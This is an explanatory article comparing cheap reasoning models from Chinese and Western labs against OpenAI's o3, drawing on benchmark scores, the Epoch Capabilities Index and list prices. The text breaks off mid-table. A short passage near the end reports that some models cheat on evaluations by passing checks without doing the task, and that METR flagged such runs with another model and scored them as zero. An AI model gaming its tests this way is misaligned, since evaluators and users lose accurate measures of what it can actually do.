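# Did China produce cheap o3-class reasoning models before Western labs?

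## What was o3, and what would count as a cheap match for it?

o3 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The American company OpenAI showed an early version on December 20, 2024, and released a different version on April 16, 2025. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's earlier o1 at less than a twentieth of the price. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and run it.

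R1 set off an argument about whether a Chinese lab would match o3 at a low price before any Western lab did. o3 was clearly better than o1, and in early 2025 it looked likely to be expensive. The answer depends partly on release dates and list prices, and partly on what people mean by "matching o3", "cheap" and "first".

### How a reasoning model works

An ordinary language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. Given a hard math problem, it tends to start on the answer at once. A reasoning model first writes out its work. It tries an approach, checks the result, and switches to another approach if the first one fails. As it writes each line, it can use everything it has written so far.

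Labs produce this habit mainly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The lab starts with a trained language model and a large stock of problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests the code must pass. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program marks each attempt right or wrong. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like that in the successful attempts more likely and text like that in the failures less likely. No one has to grade the working or tell the model which method to use.

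OpenAI kept its training recipe private, so the clearest public account of the process comes from the paper DeepSeek released with its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which had no worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for keeping its working in a marked-off space. Over thousands of training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its working also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length.

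Many outsiders had expected a more elaborate method. In December 2024 the nonprofit ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning and used a second model to judge them. DeepSeek tried tree search and step-by-step grading and reported that neither worked well for it. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models, quotes the computer scientist Sasha Rush on R1: "It's just Guess and Check." R1 showed that the simple method was enough to get near o1, but that doesn't settle what OpenAI did.

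Longer reasoning costs more because a model generates text one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning need at least ten times the computation of one thousand. Providers therefore charge per token, and they count reasoning as output even when, as with o3, the user never sees it in full. A list price of $10/$40 means $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a 500-token question that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs about 40 cents. If the model needs only 1,000 tokens, the question costs about 4.5 cents.

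The extra working improves a model's scores. Developers can often set a model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores at each setting for two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The larger one scored 56.3% on AIME 2024 at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. Going from low to high effort also raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 67.1% to 80.1%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gain was only about four points. A reasoning model therefore has a range of scores at a range of costs, and quoting its best score next to its lowest cost is misleading because no single setting gives both.

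### The o3 of December 2024 and the o3 of April 2025

OpenAI's preview of o3 drew attention largely because of its scores on ARC-AGI, a test made up of colored-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models had done badly, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The o3 preview scored 75.7% on a set of 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps largely out of public view, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use far more computation.

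The model made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper configuration and 1,024 in the expensive one. ARC Prize's token counts work out to about 335,000 and 57 million tokens per puzzle, respectively. Both come to roughly 55,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra money bought more attempts, with no sign that each attempt was longer. ARC Prize now puts the cost per puzzle at $26 for the cheaper configuration and $4,560 for the expensive one. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle for the same work.

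Those costs are estimates. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to assume a price per token, and its estimates changed with that assumption even though the model and its answers stayed the same. ARC Prize first put the expensive configuration at about $3,000 a puzzle, then in spring 2025 raised that to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The higher estimate used the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI product. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the current figure.

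Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* covers the other results OpenAI announced that day. The preview scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had reached 10%, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. On Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, it earned a rating of 2727, roughly among the top 200 people in the world. That rating came from a vote across several answers, and OpenAI did not disclose how many.

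The o3 model that OpenAI released four months later was different from the preview. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, whose *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products and added image input. Users could not give it as much computation per question as OpenAI had given the preview. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on them.

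On the same kind of puzzles, the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, ARC Prize got answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It left that result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version that ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, the released model scored under 3%.

The April model is therefore a better yardstick than the system in the December headlines, which nobody could buy. Outsiders could test the April model, and it had a list price of $10/$40 (DeepLearning.AI, *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*). In its release post, OpenAI (2025) reported that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks. It said the improvement came from another tenfold increase in both the computation used for reinforcement learning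 and the amount of reasoning at the time of use.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* later gave a fuller set of scores for the released model. The table below compares six of them, all at high effort, with those of o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day as o3.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | High-school contest mathematics | 88.9% | 92.7% |
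| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 79.6% | 58.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 20.2% | 14.7% |
| FrontierMath (with Python) | Advanced and research-level mathematics | 15.8% | 15.4% |

The FrontierMath score is well below the preview's 25%. Test conditions may have differed between the two runs, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much weaker the released model is, but the ARC-AGI results also show a drop.

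### What R1 showed in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 a month after the o3 preview but compared it with o1, describing it as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Its MIT license lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and the license terms also let people train other models on its outputs. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, so R1's price per token was about 27 times lower.

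The claim of parity was strongest in mathematics. DeepSeek reported 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above o1, and a Codeforces rating higher than 96.3% of human competitors. It reported scores slightly below o1's on tests of knowledge, including 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. In software engineering, R1 was only a little better than V3, the ordinary language model DeepSeek built it from.

Outside observers disagreed about how much those gaps mattered. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, from the research organization Epoch AI, described R1 as on par with o1 in benchmark performance. Mowshowitz, after collecting users' reports, put it "a notch below o1" and further behind the upcoming o3. Later measurements support Mowshowitz's view. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, R1 scores 139.7, o1 142.7 and the released o3 147.1. The 90% intervals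 for R1 and o1 just fail to overlap.

The argument that China might produce a cheap o3-class model before Western labs began with how quickly R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI revealed those models in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek, a company with a reported 100 to 150 engineers, had something comparable at a small fraction of the price. If o3 was more of the same recipe, there seemed little reason for the next copy to take longer.

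Several people close to the field thought o1 had been easy to copy, for reasons that might also apply to o3. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* collected their views soon after the release. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that OpenAI's proof that the method worked "did most of the heavy lifting", and that a lab which knew the dead ends could replicate o1 without tens of thousands of top-end chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in December that it is relatively easy to copy something that you know works. A participant in a closed-door meeting of Chinese investors and researchers estimated that followers need about a tenth of the computation that pioneers do.

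Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted much of this but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that nobody had yet spent much on it, so any lab with a good base model could afford to join in. He saw R1 as marking a temporary "crossover point". Once the leaders began spending heavily on this training, labs with fewer chips would fall behind. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also thought being at the frontier cost unusually little because the technique was new.

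Others doubted that R1 had shown a Chinese lead even on price. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was seven times cheaper than R1 and better in some ways. Epoch AI's index now puts that model at 136.2, a few points below R1, though their intervals overlap. Hendrycks also thought it safe to assume that almost every large lab had an o1-level model internally and was waiting to release something better. On that view, R1 looked like a lead mostly because DeepSeek published sooner.

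So the disagreement was about how expensive the next step would be. If matching o3 took only a little more reinforcement learning than matching o1, a small, efficient lab could do it within months and undercut everyone. If the cost rose tenfold with each generation, the shortage of chips would start to limit progress. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 involved a tenfold increase in training computation, which fits Amodei's premise but doesn't prove his conclusion. Ten times a small amount may still be small, and OpenAI did not publish the amount.

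### What "o3-class" can mean

Picking one benchmark is the easiest but least reliable way to declare a match. In the table above, o4-mini beats o3 on AIME 2025 but trails it by 21 points on Aider Polyglot. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, scored 91.7% on AIME 2025 against o3's 88.9%. But it scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, where o3 got 83.3%, and 10.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, about half of o3's score. Small models catch up first in contest mathematics because its problems are short and have checkable answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

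A fair comparison needs many tests and a way to combine them. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks itself, under the same conditions for every model, and averages the results to produce its Intelligence Index. This is easy to follow, and it keeps developers from choosing their own settings. But the firm has to run every model on the whole set. When models begin to score near 100% on a test, the firm replaces it with a harder one, which changes the scale, so scores from different versions of the index can't be compared.

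Epoch AI's index takes a different approach, borrowed from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different papers. The method is called item response theory. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates Chinese models, uses it as well. In its simplest form the probability that a model gets a task right is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and two units to 88%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance. The analysts feed in all the scores they have and find the values of θ and δ that together reproduce them best.

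For example, suppose model C scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. Solving the formula for θ − δ gives ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about +1 for the easy test and −1 for the hard one. The hard test is therefore 2 units harder, whatever C's ability. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the hard test's is 2.

Suppose model A took only the easy test and got 88%, while model B took only the hard test and got 50%. For A, ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so A's ability is 0 + 2 = 2. For B, ln(0.5/0.5) is 0, so B's ability is 2 + 0 = 2. The two models are equally able, although their raw scores are 38 points apart. The formula also predicts that A would get 50% on the hard test, which someone could check by giving A that test.

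Epoch AI applies the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and lets benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with ability. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The units mean little by themselves, but the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, the 7.3-point gap between R1 and the released o3 amounts to roughly six months of progress.

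An index like this gives "o3-class" a usable meaning. A strict definition requires an ECI score at or above o3's 147.1, while a loose one accepts a score within a few points of it. The 90% interval around o3's score runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so whether a model meets the strict definition can depend on a difference too small for the data to resolve. The loose definition has to stay narrow, because o1 is only 4.4 points below o3 and a definition that included it would be too broad to be useful.

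The formula also treats ability as a single quantity. A model that is superb at mathematics and mediocre at long programming jobs gets one number in between, which depends on the tests it was given. If a developer has trained a model on a benchmark's questions, the inflated score raises the model's estimated ability. The comparison also barely covers some of what o3 could do. OpenAI advertised that it could search the web and work from a photo of a whiteboard, rotating and zooming the image as it reasoned. A rival that handles only text could match o3 on every row of the table above and still be unable to work from the photo.

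### What "cheap" and "first" can mean

Most claims about cheap models refer to list price, because it's public and simple. But users pay per task, and that cost also depends on how many tokens the model uses. In an early test on PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, R1 performed about as well as the early version of o1 for a twenty-first of the cost. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet cost about a fifth as much as R1 on the same test, even though its list price of $3/$15 was several times R1's. Sonnet presumably wrote far less, but it also got poor results. So a comparison has to count tokens and include only models that can do the task.

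A model with open weights can also have several prices, because anyone with the hardware can sell access to it. One American host charged $8 per million tokens for R1 in the first days after its release, well above DeepSeek's own rate. Customers who did not want to send their data to DeepSeek had a reason to pay more.

Whether a rival counts as a cheap match for o3 also depends on the date, because OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, to $2/$8, on June 10, 2025, eight weeks after releasing it. Willison (2025) noted that the model itself was unchanged, and that a member of OpenAI's staff credited engineers who had made it more efficient to run. R1, at $0.55/$2.19, was 18 times cheaper than o3 at launch but less than four times cheaper after the cut, and it was a weaker model.

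People also use "cheap" to mean cheap to train. Low training cost was behind much of the excitement about DeepSeek, which had reported a cost of about $5.5 million for training V3, though that figure leaves out much of what the work cost. Training cost helps in estimating how many labs could build such a model and whether a chip shortage would stop them. It doesn't determine what customers pay, because a company can charge a lot for a model that was cheap to train or sell access to an expensive one at a loss.

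The plainest reading of "first" counts any public release by any lab. OpenAI is a Western lab, so its own price cut counts, as do small models from OpenAI and Google. If $2/$8 is cheap, a Chinese lab would have had to release a match before June 10, 2025. Some people who asked the question plainly meant a competitor to OpenAI, which excludes the price cut but still counts other Western labs.

The narrower reading counts only open-weight models. It suits companies that want to run the model on their own machines and governments that worry about who can get the technology, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. It also favored China from the start. In January 2025, R1 was the strongest open-weight model by a fair margin, according to Second Thoughts, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not released the weights of their leading models.

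## Who released a cheap o3-class model first?

Google and OpenAI both sold models close to o3's level, at a quarter of its launch price or less, before any Chinese lab did. Chinese labs were the first to release such a model with open weights. Who was first at the lowest prices depends on whether one trusts the scores from Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI, which rate DeepSeek's May 2025 model differently.

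The table lists the main candidates in order of release. The ECI scores and their confidence intervals come from Epoch AI's May 2026 data. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds results, so scores change slightly between versions. For example, o3 scores 147.3 in this version and 147.1 in another. Prices marked "about" are unconfirmed, so the results that depend on them are provisional.

| Release | Model | Developer | Open weights | ECI (interval) | List price |
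|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 145.1 (142.0–152.3) | $1.25/$10 |
| April 16 | o3 | OpenAI | No | 147.3 (144.2–154.3) | $10/$40 |
| April 16 | o4-mini | OpenAI | No | 146.9 (143.7–153.6) | $1.10/$4.40 |
| May 28 | R1-0528 | DeepSeek | Yes | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) | $0.55/$2.19 |
| June 10 | o3 after the price cut | OpenAI | No | 147.3 (144.2–154.3) | $2/$8 |
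| July 25 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Alibaba | Yes | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) | Varied by host |
| August 5 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Yes | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) | Varied by host |
| August 7 | GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | No | 145.6 (142.4–152.2) | About $0.25/$2 |
| November 6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Yes | 145.6 (142.4–152.1) | About $0.60/$2.50 |
| December 1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | Yes | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) | About $0.28/$0.42 |
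| December 17 | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | No | 150.9 (144.0–157.9) | About $0.50/$3 |
| January 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Yes | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | About $0.60/$3 |

The loose definition of o3-class needs a numerical cut-off, and three points below o3 is a reasonable choice. It includes any model that scores 144.3 or above and excludes o1, which scores 142.8 in the same data. The same models qualify first with any margin from 2.3 to 4.4 points.

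### Google and OpenAI in spring 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before o3. Google released an experimental version on March 25, 2025, and a preview for developers within about two weeks. Willison lists its price as $1.25/$10 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $2.50/$15 for longer ones. For the shorter prompts, that is an eighth of o3's launch price for input and a quarter for output.

Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025) described Gemini 2.5 Pro as offering nearly the same performance as o3 at a quarter of the cost, and The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* made much the same comparison. Epoch AI's scores mostly support the claim of similar performance. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is 2.2 points below o3, and the June version is only about half a point below. A version from early May scores lower than both of these, at 142.8.

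A model released before o3 can still count as o3-class, because OpenAI had previewed o3 in December and Google was plainly working toward the same level at the same time. If only models released no earlier than o3 count, o4-mini qualifies, since OpenAI released it on the same day.

o4-mini cost $1.10/$4.40, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces o3 and o4-mini, its most capable models with state-of-the-art reasoning*. That was the price of its predecessor, o3-mini, and about a ninth of the price of o3. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data it trails o3 by 0.4 points, far less than the data can resolve. The combined score hides how much weaker it was at editing code.

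OpenAI gave both models all of ChatGPT's tools, including web search, running Python code and reasoning about images. An American company was selling most of what o3 could do at a low price on the first day.

### DeepSeek's R1-0528

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, on May 28, six weeks after o3. It kept the January price of $0.55/$2.19, the permissive MIT license, and the architecture, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Its gains over the January version came from further training after the initial stage of learning from text.

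The Decoder's *Deepseek's R1 model closes the gap with OpenAI and Google* collects the scores DeepSeek reported. The table below compares them with the scores OpenAI reported for o3 at high effort. The last column shows how much of the January model's gap with o3 the update closed, as a share of the original gap.

| Benchmark | R1 (January) | R1-0528 | o3 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
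| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 81.0% | 83.3% | 81% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5% | 17.7% | 20.2% | 79% |
| Aider Polyglot | 53.3% | 71.6% | 79.6% | 70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 57.6% | 69.1% | 42% |

Each company ran its own tests, so differences of a point or two mean little. The results still show that DeepSeek had almost caught up in contest mathematics and was close on science questions, but was well behind at fixing bugs in real software. The model also used more tokens, averaging 23,000 per question on AIME 2025, up from 12,000.

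The best evidence that R1-0528 was o3-class comes from an outside firm. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025), published the day after the release, reports that the model scored 68 on an index of seven evaluations that the firm ran itself. o3 scored 70, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68, and the January R1 had scored 60. On the firm's separate coding index, only o3 and o4-mini did better.

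Artificial Analysis also argued that DeepSeek had so far kept up with OpenAI's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which would count against Amodei's prediction that labs with fewer chips would fall behind. But DeepSeek did not say how much computation the update took, and the fact that its scores kept pace on these seven tests is weaker evidence than that figure would be.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 compares much less well with OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's scale than on Artificial Analysis's. On the Artificial Analysis scale, o1 had 62, R1-0528 had 68 and o3 had 70, which put R1-0528 three quarters of the way from o1 to o3. On Epoch AI's scale, R1-0528 has 142.2, slightly below o1's 142.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model whose new version came out eight days before R1-0528, has 142.5 on the same scale.

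The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Artificial Analysis saw the largest gains on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench (a code generation test), GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. All four pose the short, self-contained problems that suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI combines a wider range of benchmarks, and DeepSeek's own figures show that the model was weaker on longer software tasks. Noise may explain some of the rest, since the interval around R1-0528's score reaches 148.2.

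R1-0528's low price is undisputed. Artificial Analysis found 14 providers selling access to the model within a day of its release. The cheapest, DeepInfra, charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.15 per million output tokens. Lambda Labs charged $0.50 and $2.18, and both were slightly cheaper than DeepSeek itself. These hosts did not build the model and have little reason to lose money promoting it, so their prices suggest that about $2 per million output tokens could cover the cost of running it. That was a strikingly low price for a model that doesn't fit on a standard server of eight Nvidia H100 chips at its normal precision.

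### How OpenAI made o3 cheap

OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% on June 10, less than two weeks after the release of R1-0528. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025) announced the cut on OpenAI's developer forum and attributed it to work on the "inference stack", the software and hardware that run a finished model.

Customers had reason to check that the model was unchanged, because a company can make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. A quantized model needs less memory and runs faster, but it may give slightly worse answers. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, said OpenAI had not done this: "Not quantized. Weights are the same" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name, because silent changes would annoy the developers who build on it.

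A model can get cheaper to run even if its weights stay the same. The cost of a token is roughly the hardware's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If a server costs $100 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, each million tokens costs $10. If better software lets the same server handle more requests at once and produce 50 million tokens an hour, the cost falls to $2 per million.

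OpenAI did not publish its costs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price cut came from engineering. A fivefold efficiency gain in eight weeks would be very fast. Willison also pointed out that the new price was the same as that of GPT-4.1, an ordinary language model OpenAI had released two days before o3. The launch price probably included a generous margin, and OpenAI gave some of it up.

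Competition gave OpenAI a reason to cut o3's price. The Decoder linked the cut to Google's pricing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model* compared the new price with DeepSeek's $0.55/$2.19 per million input/output tokens.

Microsoft's *o-series Updates* (2025) also listed o3 at $2/$8 on its Azure cloud, backdated to June 1, so the lower price was not just a short promotion on OpenAI's own service. After the cut, o3 cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro for input and less for output. Since reasoning models generate far more tokens than they take in on hard problems, o3 was often the cheaper of the two per token.

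The price cut matters for the argument about China because OpenAI could make o3 cheap without training anything, whereas most people had pictured a race to build a second o3. To be first under the strict definition at this price, a Chinese lab would have needed a model scoring 147.3 or above in the eight weeks after o3's release. The best Chinese model in that period was R1-0528, which scored five points lower.

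### The first Chinese model to pass o3

Alibaba came closer on July 25 with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 (Qwen3 Thinking). It scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, 1.5 points below o3, and is the first Chinese model to meet the loose definition on that index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reached about the same level in November, and DeepSeek V3.2 came within 0.8 points of o3 on December 1. In an analysis covering models up to that month, Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had surpassed o3.

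Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the first one listed above o3. Moonshot released it on January 27, 2026, a little over nine months after o3. It scores 148.2, about one point higher than o3, but the two models' intervals overlap almost completely (144.2 to 154.3 for o3 and 145.1 to 154.6 for K2.5).

The overlap between the intervals overstates the uncertainty about the models' order. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150 by definition, yet the May 2026 data give it an interval of 146.4 to 157.6. The earlier data gave GPT-5 no interval, and o3's was only 144.5 to 148.8. The newer intervals therefore seem to include uncertainty about the whole scale, which would move strong models' scores up or down together without changing their order.

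Epoch AI gets around this by comparing models within the same simulated dataset. Many times over, it draws a random sample from all its benchmark results, allowing repeats, refits the index and notes which model comes out ahead. In its work on open-weight models, it treats a follower as having plausibly caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. That is a lenient test, and V3.2 would very likely have passed it against o3 in December.

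Comparing successive versions of the index also gives a sense of how firm the ranking is. The October 2025 figures come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis that scored each effort level separately, and the figures for o3 and o4-mini are at high effort.

| Model | October 2025 | Around the end of 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 144.2 | 146.8 | 147.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 146.1 | 146.2 | 146.7 |
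| o4-mini | 143.4 | 144.9 | 146.9 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Not scored | 145.3 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Not yet released | 144.6 | 146.5 |
| R1-0528 | 139.6 | 141.8 | 142.2 |

The models didn't change between versions of the index, but Epoch AI refitted it with more results. Around the end of 2025, Qwen3 Thinking was slightly ahead of o4-mini, and by May it was a point behind. Between those two versions, V3.2 and o4-mini each gained about 1.4 points on o3, which is more than K2.5's lead. In the October version, the model Google released on June 5 was two points above o3. On those figures, a different Western model had beaten o3 at a low price five days before OpenAI's price cut.

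Only R1-0528 stays about the same distance from o3. It trails by 4.5 to 5.1 points in every version, so its low rating from Epoch AI doesn't depend on which version a reader picks.

The date China matched o3 depends on how close a match has to be. With a three-point margin, it is July 2025. With the one-point margin Epoch AI used to compare American and Chinese models, it is December 2025, based on the May 2026 scores. With no margin, it is January 2026.

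### The answer under each definition

The table uses price ceilings of a quarter ($2.50/$10), an eighth ($1.25/$5), and a sixteenth (about $0.63/$2.50) of o3's launch price of $10/$40. It lists the first model to meet each combination of price ceiling and score, based on Epoch AI's May 2026 scores.

| Definition | Up to $2.50/$10 | Up to $1.25/$5 | Up to $0.63/$2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any release, loose | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | OpenAI: o4-mini, April 2025 | Alibaba: Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025; or OpenAI: GPT-5 mini, August 2025 |
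| Any release, strict | OpenAI: o3 after the cut, June 2025 | Google: Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Open weights, loose | Alibaba: Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | Alibaba: Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | Alibaba: Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025; or DeepSeek: V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Open weights, strict | Moonshot: Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Moonshot: Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | None by January 2026 |

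Each entry that lists Qwen3 Thinking is based on the assumption that some host sold it under the price ceiling. If no host sold it under the lowest ceiling, GPT-5 mini replaces it among all releases, and V3.2-Exp, a trial version of V3.2 that scores 145.2, replaces it among open-weight models.

If closed models count, Western labs were clearly first at the two higher price ceilings. Under the strict definition, though, their lead at $1.25/$5 was only six weeks, the gap between the releases of Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. At the lowest ceiling, no model had matched o3's score by the end of January 2026. V3.2 came closest, and its output price was about a twentieth of o3's, even after o3's price cut.

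Excluding OpenAI, as people do when they ask about its competitors, changes one result completely. Google is still first under the loose definition at $2.50/$10. But without o4-mini, no Western model meets the loose definition at $1.25/$5 before Qwen3 Thinking, so Alibaba is first. Excluding only the price cut, because it wasn't a new model, changes less. The first model under the strict definition at $2.50/$10 is then GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7 at about $1.25/$10.

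By any standard for o3-class that at least one open-weight model meets, a Chinese lab released the first one to meet it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below o1, despite its excellent results in contest mathematics. European labs were further back. France's Mistral released its open-weight reasoning model Magistral Small on the day of OpenAI's price cut, and it scores 133.2, below the January version of R1.

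On the Artificial Analysis index, China's first loose match for o3 was R1-0528 in May, rather than Qwen3 Thinking in July as on Epoch AI's index. This also makes DeepSeek the first to reach a loose match under the lowest price ceiling, since R1-0528 was two points from o3 at $0.55/$2.19, ten weeks before GPT-5 mini came out. The results at the higher ceilings don't change, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were already on sale. DeepSeek's claim to have been first at the lowest ceiling therefore depends on the index's seven tests, most of them well known to every lab, and CAISI has since tested Chinese models on others.

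## Do Chinese models score as well on tests their makers did not choose?

Chinese models mostly score worse on tests their makers did not choose, although the gap depends on the kind of task. In contest mathematics, they do about as well as the best American models, whoever runs the test. On unfamiliar software jobs, hacking tasks and visual puzzles, they have fallen well behind. In an extreme case, R1-0528 came within two points of o3 on Artificial Analysis's index but finished about 40 points behind it on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of ARC Prize's colored-grid puzzles.

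Later Chinese models outscored o3 on those puzzles too. Outside testing therefore mostly bears on when China had a cheap model that matched o3, and it weakens DeepSeek's claim to have had one in May 2025.

### How a public benchmark can flatter a model

Copies of public benchmark questions, often with answers, end up in the web text that labs collect for training. A lab may train on them without intending to, and its model can then repeat an answer it has seen without being able to solve the problem. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions by itself and has memorized the answers to a random 30% of all the questions. It would get that 30% right, plus 60% of the remaining 70%, for a total score of 72%. On a new test of the same difficulty, it would score 60%.

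A lab can also train toward a test without using its questions, for example by giving the model thousands of similar contest problems. The model then becomes good at contest problems, even secret ones, but its score is a poor guide to how well it handles other work. Measuring that requires a different kind of task.

Selective reporting can make a model look better without any special training. If two equally able models take 20 tests, each will win about half of them by chance, and a lab that publishes only its wins will seem to have the better model. Real cases are milder. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude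 Fable 5. Moonshot didn't hide its losses, but it still picked the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that all the scores came from the model's maximum effort setting, and he thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

One way to look for memorized answers is to compare a model's score on an old contest with its score on the next year's edition. The blogger gleech did this with the AIME. R1 scored about ten points lower on AIME 2025, which took place after its release, than on AIME 2024. The newer contest may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that R1 had memorized answers. Gleech also cited a fresh version of GSM, a set of school math problems, on which a model from the Chinese company 01.AI lost a quarter of its score.

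Models can also cheat during the test, for instance by passing a check without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran R1-0528 and five other Chinese models eight times each on 131 tasks. It used another model to flag suspicious runs and scored the ones that cheated as zero.

### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

ARC Prize tests models on puzzles it calls semi-private, because a limited number of outside companies may have seen them. By June 2025 it had complete results for o3 at high effort. The table shows scores from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

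| Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | $0.41 |
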